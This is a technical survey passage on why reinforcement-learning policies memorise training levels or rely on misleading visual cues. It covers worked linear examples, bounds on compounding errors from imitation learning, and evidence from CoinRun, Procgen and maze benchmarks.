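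Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the cost. Here the slope of the cost is the same for both weights, −2(1 − w₁ − w₂)s², so each update adds the same amount to both and the difference between them never changes. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5. If they start at 0 and 0.2, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. Further training doesn't change them, because the slope is zero once the cost is zero.

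Now suppose y = −s in the target. The next state becomes (1 − w₁ + w₂)s, which equals 2w₂s for any policy that was perfect in the source. The table shows what happens to five such policies when the state starts at 1.

| w₁ | w₂ | Next state in source | Next state in target | State after ten steps in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
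| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1,024 |

With equal weights, the two cues cancel and the policy does nothing. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it pushes the cart away from the mark, multiplying the distance by 1.2 at every step. The five policies have identical source scores, so choosing among them by training return would not help.

The strength of a cue also affects how much the policy relies on it, even when both cues are equally accurate in training. Suppose y = 3s in the source, as if the irrelevant cue had three times the contrast. Its weight grows three times as fast, and training from zero ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. Nine-tenths of the action then comes from y. If the sign of y flips in the target, the state grows by a factor of 1.8 each step and reaches 357 after ten steps.

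Training on both signs of y removes the problem. A perfect policy must then satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Gradient descent reaches this solution from any starting weights. One contrasting environment is enough here because y is a single number, but an image has thousands of numbers, and a few training levels may leave many of its misleading patterns untested.

### From two cues to a thousand dimensions

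Song and colleagues analysed a larger version of this problem, the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory. The state is a list of numbers, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and action. They used this model because its cost can be computed exactly, so random rewards and random exploration do not obscure the effect of the observations.

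The matrix W_c maps the state to the part of the observation that all levels share, and W_θ maps the state to the part that differs between levels. Both preserve all the information in the state. By default, the shared part has 100 dimensions and the varying part has 1,000. The policy multiplies the whole observation by a matrix K to obtain the action.

With one training level, infinitely many policies are again optimal. For any number α, the policy can take a share α of the correct action from the shared part and the remaining 1 − α from the varying part. Only α = 1 is optimal across all levels. The paper proves that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent does not remove the part of the policy that depends on W_θ.

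Training on more levels reduces the policy's reliance on irrelevant cues, and an extension of the two-cue example shows by how much. Suppose there are m training levels, each with its own irrelevant cue that is zero in the other levels. Let w be the weight on the shared cue and v the weight on each irrelevant one. If the weights start at zero, w is always m times as large as v, because every level contributes to w but only one contributes to each v. A perfect score in every training level also requires w + v = 1, so training ends with w = m/(m + 1). The shared cue supplies half of the action with one level, two-thirds with two and nine-tenths with nine, and its share approaches one as m grows.

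The one-step theorem gives the same share. It assumes that the irrelevant parts of the training levels do not overlap, which requires enough dimensions to keep them apart. If the weights start at zero, the expected cost on a new level after training on m levels is about 1/(m + 1)² of the cost of doing nothing. That is about a quarter with one training level and a hundredth with nine.

The random weights that networks normally start from can do much more harm. Gradient descent changes them only in directions that affect the training cost. In other directions they keep their random values, which may affect what the policy does on a new level. With a 10-dimensional state, 1,000 irrelevant dimensions, ten training levels and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, the theorem gives an expected cost of about 50 on new levels. The trained policy has a cost of zero on the levels it trained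 on, and doing nothing would give a cost of 5. The part of the cost that comes from the starting weights grows with the square of their standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cost would be about 0.55.

Song and colleagues have no equivalent formula for the full, multi-step problem, but they did run experiments on it. The gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, which the one-step theory does not predict. They suggest that gradient descent finds worse solutions because the full problem has a more complicated cost surface.

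### Wider and deeper networks

In the linear-quadratic experiments, the gap shrank when Song and colleagues added layers or made them wider, even though a larger network might be expected to have a larger gap because it has more weights with which to fit irrelevant details. They replaced the single matrix K with a product of several matrices, which is equivalent to adding layers. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so the extra layers did not let the policy represent anything new.

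The improvement must therefore come from how gradient descent moves through the larger set of weights. Researchers call this implicit regularisation, because the network's structure makes some solutions more likely even though the training objective has no term that rewards them. An explicit penalty would have solved this artificial problem too easily, because the irrelevant numbers always occupied the same positions in the observation, and a penalty on the first layer's weights could stop the policy from using them.

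The researchers applied the same construction to standard control tasks from Gym, a library of test environments. They trained on ten levels with PPO, one of the algorithms from the video-background tests. The shared part of the observation had 30 dimensions and the varying part had 100. Training improved test performance substantially on balancing a pole and on a simulated swimmer, but not on some other tasks. How much irrelevant features hurt performance therefore depends on the task's dynamics.

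Larger networks often helped here too, but the benefit depended on their design. Extra layers improved test performance on the pole task in networks with tanh activations, and extra width helped on the swimmer task in networks with ReLU activations. Adding tanh layers sometimes made training worse, as it did for HalfCheetah, a running robot. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made deeper ReLU networks easier to train and reduced the gap between training and test performance.

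For convolutional networks, the researchers turned the state into an 84 by 84 image, half from f and half from g_θ. IMPALA-LARGE did best on new levels, followed by IMPALA and then NatureCNN. The three had ranked in the same order on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, so the artificial images reproduced a pattern from a real game. IMPALA-LARGE also memorised less than IMPALA in a test that showed only g_θ.

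Larger networks don't reliably generalize better, though. The researchers also trained large image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. AlexNet and residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored 10 in training. On new levels, the residual networks scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 respectively, and AlexNet scored 3.0.

Larger networks may also do harm in some cases. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that researchers often attribute shortcuts to a tendency of oversized networks to learn simple patterns first. For supervised learning, it relates reliance on an irrelevant feature to how simple that feature is and how strongly it correlates with the right answer. In the linear-quadratic experiments, the relevant and irrelevant parts were both linear copies of the state, so neither was a simpler kind of pattern. In a real game, a timer may be much easier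 to read than the terrain. The tendency to learn simple patterns first could then favour the timer, and results from the artificial tasks would not carry over.

Standard theory does not explain the benefit of size either. Many bounds for supervised learning estimate a network's generalisation gap from the norms, or sizes, of its weight matrices. Song and colleagues checked several of these bounds against the linear-quadratic results. A bound based on spectral norms, which measure how much each matrix can stretch its input, diverged at two layers. Terms that account for the number of weights grew too fast, and two measures that had worked for deeper networks in supervised learning failed here. For width, only a product of nuclear norms, another measure of matrix size, tracked the gap.

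The researchers also tried to predict the gap on CoinRun from margins. A margin is how much higher a network scores its chosen action than the next best one, divided by a norm. As the networks grew, the norms dominated the calculation and the average margin fell, even though the larger networks performed better on new levels. None of these measures could replace a test in new environments.

### Cues that depend on the policy's own behaviour

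In the two-cue example, the environment supplies the misleading cue. The timer in Sonic, by contrast, predicts the character's position only if the agent keeps moving through the level in the same way. Suau (2025) studies this problem in *Breaking Habits* and calls it "policy confounding". The policy's own behaviour creates a link between an observation and reward, and the policy then learns to depend on that link.

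His example is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key. It always starts near the key, collects it and walks to the door. It always has the key in the second half of the corridor, so position alone is enough to choose the right action there. If the agent instead starts next to the door, with the corridor and its rules unchanged, a policy that uses only position will go straight to the door without the key.

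This kind of confounding can get worse during training. As the policy improves, it repeats the successful route more often and collects fewer examples that break the correlation. Suau shows that the advantage, which many algorithms use to adjust the policy, partly counteracts this. The advantage is the estimated return of an action minus the average return expected from the current state. Suau proves that using it gives common state-action pairs smaller updates, and rare pairs larger ones, than using the return alone.

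In three simple environments, agents trained with the advantage coped with departures from their usual route, while agents trained on estimated returns alone failed. Using the advantage is at best a partial remedy for observational overfitting. PPO normally uses it already, and the PPO policies in the Gym experiments still had a generalization gap. The advantage can only give more weight to rare experiences that the agent has had, so it can't help if every training experience contains the same link between the timer and the terrain.

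### How small errors grow

A policy's mistake affects its next input, because its action changes the state, whereas an image classifier that misreads one picture can still read the next one correctly. In the two-cue example, the policy with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 should move the cart from 1 to 0, but moves it to 1.2. The correct action is now −1.2, but the policy moves the cart another 0.24 in the wrong direction, so the error grows with each step.

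If we checked this policy only on the states it visited in the source, we would find one error, with a cost of 1.44. The cart starts at 1 and then stays at 0, where the policy acts correctly even with the altered cue. When the policy runs in the target for ten steps, the costs add up to about 122.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that explains why a purely visual change can have such effects. The theorem covers reactive policies, which choose each action from the current observation alone, and assumes that the dynamics and rewards do not depend on the image. In each underlying state, the policy and the images that the renderer produces there determine the probability of each action. These probabilities define a policy that acts directly on states. The theorem states that changing the renderer has exactly the same effect on states, actions and return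 as replacing one such state-based policy with another in an unchanged environment.

In the two-cue example, changing y from s to −s has the same effect as changing only the sign of w₂. The return lost under the input shift is therefore the difference in return between two policies for the same task, which depends on which actions change and in which states.

The experiments in the same paper fit this account. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO on a two-dimensional platform game and changed one visual feature at a time, using 34 pairs of training and test settings. Changing the background or the lighting and colour of the whole image often made the success rate collapse, while changing the character's appearance did comparatively little harm. Under several changes, the character kept moving forward but no longer completed the task. One would expect this if the policy still chose well in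 most states but badly in a few that mattered.

### Limits on compounding

The best-known formal result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let every step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

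J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The probability that the learner departs from the expert at some point is at most Tε. After its first mistake, it may reach states that the expert never visited, where training on the expert's data gives no guarantee about its actions. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, for at most T steps. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

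If the learner errs once in 1,000 actions, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 on a task of 100 steps and 1,000 on a task of 1,000 steps. The second figure is the cost of failing at every step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks do produce this quadratic growth. They also give a much smaller bound for tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. If u is 5, the bound for the 1,000-step task falls from 1,000 to 5. But ε here is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

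Their algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by running the learner, asking the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during training.

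The first bound also applies to input shift if we treat the policy on clean images as the expert and the same policy on altered images as the learner. The equivalence theorem allows this for reactive policies if the costs are bounded. Then ε is the probability that the alteration changes the action, averaged over the states of a clean run. In the worst case, a disturbance that changes one action in 1,000 could therefore ruin a long episode, but a walking robot that corrects its balance at every step may lose very little.

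*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly treats the policy's behaviour in the test environment as a second policy in the training environment, and bounds the difference in return by how far the two policies' action probabilities diverge. A small divergence guarantees a small loss in return, but the loss can also be small when the divergence is large, because some actions hardly affect the return.

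Counting wrong actions makes less sense for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces. A learned policy almost never matches the expert's force exactly, so ε would be close to 1 even for an excellent copy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the size of the errors instead, and find that compounding can be much worse than quadratic. They assume that the expert and the learner are smooth, deterministic functions of the state, and that the learner learns only from recordings of the expert. For some tasks, the learner's error when it runs exceeds its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

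This happens even in stable systems, where disturbances fade quickly both without control and under the expert's control. In one simulation, applying no control caused larger errors at first, but the errors did not accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy. Similarly, in the two-cue example, the policy that does nothing in the target does better than the one that pushes the cart the wrong way.

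Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the exponential growth, either with expert data that covers a wide enough range of states or with a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time. Their theorems are about imperfect copying of the expert when observations are unchanged, so they show how a control system can amplify errors but do not bound the loss from an altered image.

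### A bound based on representations

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, relate the loss to the encoder. Their key quantity, ϱ, is the largest distance between the representation of a clean image and that of its altered version, over all states. If the dynamics and the starting states are the same in both domains, their bound for a fixed policy is

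gap ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ).

L_π limits how much the action can change for a given change in the representation, and L_r limits how much the reward can change for a given change in the action. The last factor is the sum of the discounts over an episode of T + 1 steps, where γ is the discount factor. For a long episode with γ = 0.99, this sum is about 100. If L_r is 1, L_π is 2 and ϱ is 0.05, the gap would be at most 10.

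The theorem assumes that the policy, encoder, rewards and dynamics are all Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that all randomness in an episode can be drawn before the episode begins. A collision or a fall can violate the assumption about dynamics, because a tiny difference in movement may have a large effect. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not cover tasks with abrupt changes.

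A more serious limitation of the bound is that its proof compares the actions for clean and altered images along the same sequence of states, so it leaves out how a changed action alters later states. If the reward depends only on the current state, for example, L_r is zero and the formula gives a gap of zero for any policy. But an altered image can still change the policy's action and lead to a state with lower reward.

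The paper's other assumptions can supply the missing term. An altered image changes the action by at most L_πϱ, which moves the next state by a limited amount. This has the same effect as a small change in the dynamics, for which the full theorem has a separate term that depends on a growth factor ν. This factor combines the sensitivity of the dynamics, the encoder and the policy. If ν is greater than 1, the bound on the difference between states grows exponentially.

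The corrected bound would account for compounding, but it could be far too pessimistic. In the two-cue example, ν is about 2, even though the policy brings the cart to the mark in one step in the source. Lipschitz constants bound the size of a response but not its direction, so they can be the same whether an action corrects an error or increases it.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether methods that generalise well have representations that change less when the images are altered. They trained six methods for 500,000 steps on simulated control tasks, collected runs in the plain environment, and then changed the colours or backgrounds in the recorded images. For each method, they measured how much the representations and actions changed, using 100 episodes and five random seeds. DrQ generally had the largest changes in both and the weakest generalisation. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalise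 better, usually had smaller changes.

The pattern did not hold on a task in which a two-legged figure has to stand. With strong colour changes and with difficult video backgrounds, DrQ's representations changed less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions changed more. With easier video backgrounds, DrQ's representations and actions both changed less than SVEA's, and DrQ scored higher (873 against 795).

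Part of the explanation is that distances in two encoders have no common scale. If we double every number in a representation and halve the weights applied to it, the policy chooses the same actions, but ϱ doubles. An encoder that gives every image the same representation has a ϱ of zero but is useless. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the change in actions is probably the better measure, since it combines the movement of the representation with the policy's sensitivity to it. Their measurements still come from recorded clean runs, so they cannot show what the policy would do in the states that its own errors lead to.

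## How much variety in training stops a policy from memorising?

In the two-cue example, one contrasting environment was enough to make the misleading cue useless, but an image contains far more cues. To measure how many environments a policy needs, researchers have mostly used games like those in Procgen, which generate a level from each seed. They train a policy on levels from a fixed set of seeds and test it on levels from other seeds.

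Kirk and colleagues describe such a game as a contextual Markov decision process, which is a collection of decision processes, one for each value of a context. Here the context is the seed. Because the training and held-out levels come from the same distribution, the generalisation gap in this test measures how much of the training score depends on the particular levels in the training set.

A large gap suggests that a policy will fail when its inputs change, because a policy that cannot handle new samples of familiar scenery is unlikely to handle unfamiliar scenery. A small gap is weaker evidence that the policy will cope, since the test covers only what the generator varies. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so a policy could pass by running right without looking for the coin. A gap can also have causes other than appearance. New levels have new terrain, and a policy may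 perceive it correctly but lack the skill to cross it.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to measure the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. The character starts at the far left of each level and earns a single reward for reaching the coin. Touching an obstacle ends the episode. The researchers used PPO to train agents on eight training sets ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth agent on an effectively unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

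The agent trained on unlimited levels saw about 2 million, one per episode. If episodes were about equally long for all agents, an agent trained on 100 levels would have played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent trained on 16,000 levels about 125 times. The table shows the percentage of levels that NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA network solved.

| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, unseen | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen |
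|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that NatureCNN overfits substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. At 16,000, the gap between its success rates on training levels and unseen levels is 1.7 points. Some of that may be noise, since the agent trained on unlimited levels has a gap of 0.8 and can hardly have memorised anything. But the agent trained on 16,000 levels also had a success rate on unseen levels 2.5 points lower than the agent with unlimited levels, so a little more variety would probably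 still have helped.

IMPALA needed far fewer levels, and its gap had fallen to 1.8 points at 4,000 levels. But with only 100 training levels, the two networks did equally badly on unseen ones, so the better architecture did not make up for a lack of variety.

The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on unseen levels. The gap had nearly closed at 6,400 levels (11.7 against 11.4). In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues found a sizeable gap even with 20,000 training mazes. With 32,000, agents solved 98.6% of their training mazes and 93.1% of unseen ones, and the gap did not fall below one point until 64,000. The maze agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, so it has to remember where it has been. Some of the gap may therefore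 come from the network's memory rather than its perception.

### Regularisation and randomness

The same researchers fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried to narrow IMPALA's gap with standard methods from supervised learning. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, reduced the gap noticeably. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped less. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, and drawing random coloured rectangles over the images also improved test performance. Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and rectangles was only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggests they address much the same cause.

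Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these methods. Cobbe and colleagues either sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one or increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The two changes gave similar improvements. The comparison with the other methods is not exact, because these agents trained for 512 million steps and those with an L2 penalty trained for 256 million.

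### Procgen

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

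In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the training score. In supervised learning, adding examples often lowers the training score because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that agents learn skills on easy levels that help with harder ones, so a larger set acts as a curriculum.

They also trained agents without this variety, on a fixed sequence of levels. An agent moved to the next level when it completed one, and the episode ended if it failed at any point. This resembles training on an ordinary Atari game. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers randomised the sequence, the test scores indicated that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

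Training repeatedly on 10,000 levels takes a lot of compute, so the researchers recommended 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, for routine comparisons. These small sets remain standard. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on the first 200 easy levels of each game and tests on later seeds. A good result under this protocol means that a method copes well with limited variety, but it doesn't show that 200 levels are enough to stop a policy from memorising.

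### Reading a gap on Procgen

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained policies with a policy that picks actions at random on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of eight games for 8 million steps, and extended training to 25 million steps on three of the games.

The clearest case of memorisation was Heist, a game that gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise. After 25 million steps, the policies averaged 6.94 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random actions, and 3.00 on unseen levels, compared with 3.15 for random actions. They completed about 69% of their training levels but did no better than random actions on new ones. Comparing the policies only with their own training scores would show a gap of 3.94 points, but not that they had fallen to the level of random actions.

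A gap near zero can make a policy look better than it is. On Procgen's version of CoinRun, Keshari's policies had a gap of only 0.02 after 8 million steps, even with 200 training levels. They scored 5.72 on unseen levels, against 3.28 for random actions, so they had learned something general but were far from mastering the game. They had probably not trained for long enough to memorise their levels, since in the original CoinRun experiment, training for 256 million steps on 500 levels left gaps of 19 to 27 percentage points. In another game, StarPilot, the gap was indistinguishable from zero at 8 million steps and was 2.11 points at 25 million, although the longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game.

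### Tasks that can only be memorised

A policy can score worse on test levels than on training levels without having memorised anything, because it may have learned a general rule that is only roughly right. Some researchers have therefore designed training tasks with no general rule to learn, so that a policy can succeed only by memorising individual levels.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) used grid mazes in which an agent collects rewarding objects and avoids harmful ones. The highest possible score was 2.1 in every maze. With ordinary rewards, convolutional networks scored 2.1 on their training mazes, however many there were. On unseen mazes they scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

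The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with a fixed probability. Each training maze kept the same flips, so an agent could learn them by playing the maze repeatedly. When the probability was one half, an object's appearance gave no information about its value. The networks still scored 2.1 on 100 such training mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000, although an untrained agent would be expected to score below zero. Their scores on unseen mazes were all negative.

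These networks could therefore have memorised 1,000 ordinary mazes, but they scored 2.0 on unseen ones, which shows that they had learned a rule. Variety can prevent memorisation well before a network runs out of capacity, if the task has a regular pattern to learn.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on continuous control tasks. They divided the possible states into three regions and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each starting seed. On a simulated throwing task, policies trained on one seed easily memorised the random rewards. Memorising was much harder with 100 seeds, and policies instead followed what remained of the true reward. The same happened in Cartpole, where the agent balances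 a pole on a cart. But Cartpole is a less sensitive test, because almost any policy that prolongs an episode to collect positive random rewards also does well at the original task.

Their other experiments, with unaltered rewards, suggest how much variety simple tasks need. About 10 starting seeds were enough for Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, and five for throwing a ball at a single target. When the researchers added four more targets and told the policy which one to hit, it still overfitted with 100 seeds.

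The form of the input mattered too. In Cartpole, policies that received the four physical variables did not overfit, but policies that received images clearly did. In a third experiment, the agent uncovered parts of a hidden photograph and had to classify it, and a gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 images. The low-dimensional tasks that researchers often use may therefore greatly understate how much variety a policy with a camera needs.

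### Why a larger network may memorise less

Song and colleagues tested memorisation by showing policies only the irrelevant part of the observation, which encodes the underlying state differently in each level. A policy can then succeed in training only by learning each level's encoding separately.

When the underlying task was a linear-quadratic regulator, NatureCNN (about 600,000 parameters) could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA (about 622,000) could memorise two but not five, and IMPALA-LARGE (about 823,000) could not memorise even two. IMPALA-LARGE therefore memorised the least despite having the most parameters, and it also generalised best when the relevant features were present.

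A network's capacity is the range of functions its weights could represent, but whether it memorises also depends on which of those functions training finds, and both the architecture and the data influence that. Song and colleagues attribute their result to implicit regularisation, and suggest that the extra residual blocks steer training away from solutions that memorise. Another possible explanation is that the deeper network is harder to train on these artificial images. Its failure to memorise two levels in this test does not prove that it lacks the capacity to do so.

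Network size had a different effect in the maze experiments. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues compared their ordinary convolutional networks with larger ones and with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to all units in the next layer. The first column of scores measures memorisation, and the second measures generalisation.

| Network | Training score, 10,000 mazes with random rewards | Unseen mazes, after training on 100 ordinary ones |
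|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Larger convolutional | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Here the larger convolutional network memorised the most and also generalised best. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which suits a task where an object has the same value wherever it appears. MLPs have to learn that value separately for different positions. Memorising capacity did not predict generalisation in either study. The match between the architecture and the task's regularities better explains both sets of results.

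Recent work on image classifiers also separates memorisation from overfitting. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a random label alongside its true one. They trained the main network on the true labels and a small additional output layer on the random ones. Since random labels follow no pattern, the additional layer could predict them only from details of individual images that the main network had retained. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

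Becker and colleagues then penalised the main network for retaining those details. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it for a different network on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images. They suggest that memorising helps when some kinds of image have very few examples. They did not test this on rare kinds of game level, but the result is a reason not to treat all memorisation as harmful.

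### Noise does not always expose memorisation

Before held-out levels became common, researchers often guarded against memorisation by adding randomness to the game. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested two such methods in their mazes. One started the agent in a random position. The other, called sticky actions, repeated the previous action with 25% probability instead of carrying out the new one.

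Adding randomness during training improved test scores slightly, but agents still fitted mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. Adding it during testing also failed to reveal memorisation, because agents that did badly on unseen mazes still scored highly on their training mazes.

Randomness of this kind exposes an agent that replays a fixed list of actions without looking at the screen, but a neural network that has memorised a maze can still recognise it from a slightly different position and recover. Random actions helped in CoinRun, so noise can help in some games. Testing whether a policy has learned a general rule still requires separate levels, because a policy that has memorised the training levels can pass a test that only adds noise to them.

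### When the best policy hedges

The usual explanation for memorisation is that the network learned the wrong features. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard training has a further problem that better features alone cannot fix.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can learn to read the map at the entrance, which shows the right enclosure, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time. Standard training favours the map because the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. A new zoo's map also shows the right enclosure, but the robot may misread it. Unless the robot reads more than 95% of new maps correctly, it does better by looking through the windows, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

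The map shows the full state, so the task is fully observed. After limited training, however, several ways of reading a new map still fit everything the robot has experienced, so from the robot's point of view part of the state is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to limited knowledge. At the start of each episode, one of the environments consistent with the training data is drawn at random, and the agent is not told which. If the assumed probabilities of the environments are right, the average return in this problem equals the expected return at test time.

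In one experiment, an agent had to keep guessing what a picture of clothing showed until it was right, losing one point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN learned to give the same answer every time it saw the same picture. This was ideal for the training pictures, but on a new one the agent either succeeded at once or repeated its mistake until the episode ended. Two altered versions performed equally well in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed randomly after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels in order of confidence.

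Hedging can greatly reduce an agent's average loss. Suppose the training data imply a 90% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 10% chance that it shows a coat. An episode lasts up to 100 guesses, and each wrong guess loses one point. An agent that always answers "shirt" loses 100 points one time in ten, or 10 points on average. An agent that remembers its guesses can try "coat" second, which reduces the average loss to 0.1 points.

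Without memory, the best policy is to choose each label at random, and Ghosh and colleagues show that its probability should be proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here that gives 75% for "shirt" and 25% for "coat". The expected number of guesses is then 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6, so the policy makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the answer is. An entropy bonus does not account for that uncertainty, and they prove that it can fail badly in some problems.

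The LEEP method trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random selection of the training levels. It penalises each policy for departing from a combined policy, which favours any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, but LEEP's score did not decline in this way. Mixing several separately trained policies also beat PPO, but by less, so some of LEEP's advantage comes from using more than one network.

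Keshari's experiments on Procgen are partly consistent with this account. Keshari ran each trained policy in two ways, sampling actions from the policy's probabilities or always taking the most probable action. On unseen levels of Miner, the policies scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 without it, compared with 1.17 for random actions. Keshari suggests that a deterministic policy can repeat a failing movement indefinitely, whereas sampling eventually breaks the cycle. But without sampling, the policies also scored only about 1.2 on their training levels, so uncertainty about new levels cannot be the whole cause. In FruitBot, the policies scored higher when they always took the most probable action (25.79) than when they sampled (22.89).

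### Estimating value draws in details of the level

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a separate pressure on policies to memorise. In many algorithms, the policy shares an encoder with the critic, which has to estimate returns that often depend on details of the level that do not affect the right action.

They give an example from Ninja, another Procgen game. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, and the correct action in both is to move right. A trained agent takes 24 steps to finish the level with a black background and 50 to finish the one with a blue background. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position is worth about 7.9 in the black level and 6.1 in the blue one. The opening positions differ only in their backgrounds,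 so the critic can fit these values only by associating black with a high return and blue with a low one. If the policy shares the critic's encoder, it can use this association too.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore use separate networks for the policy and the value function. They cite earlier work in which separation alone left the policy with too weak a training signal to make progress on many tasks. To compensate, they also train the policy network to predict the advantage of each action. Because the advantage is a relative measure, it should depend less than the value does on how much of the level remains. They also train the policy's encoder so that another network cannot predict which of two observations came first in an episode. The full method set a new record on Procgen.

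Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* by estimating how much information a representation contains about which training level the agent is in. After they separated the networks in PPO, the policy's encoder contained 20% less of this information than the shared encoder had, and the critic's contained 35% more. In their experiments, even plain separation improved both training and test scores, contrary to the earlier work that Raileanu and Fergus cite. Extra parameters do not explain the improvement, since the separated networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many.

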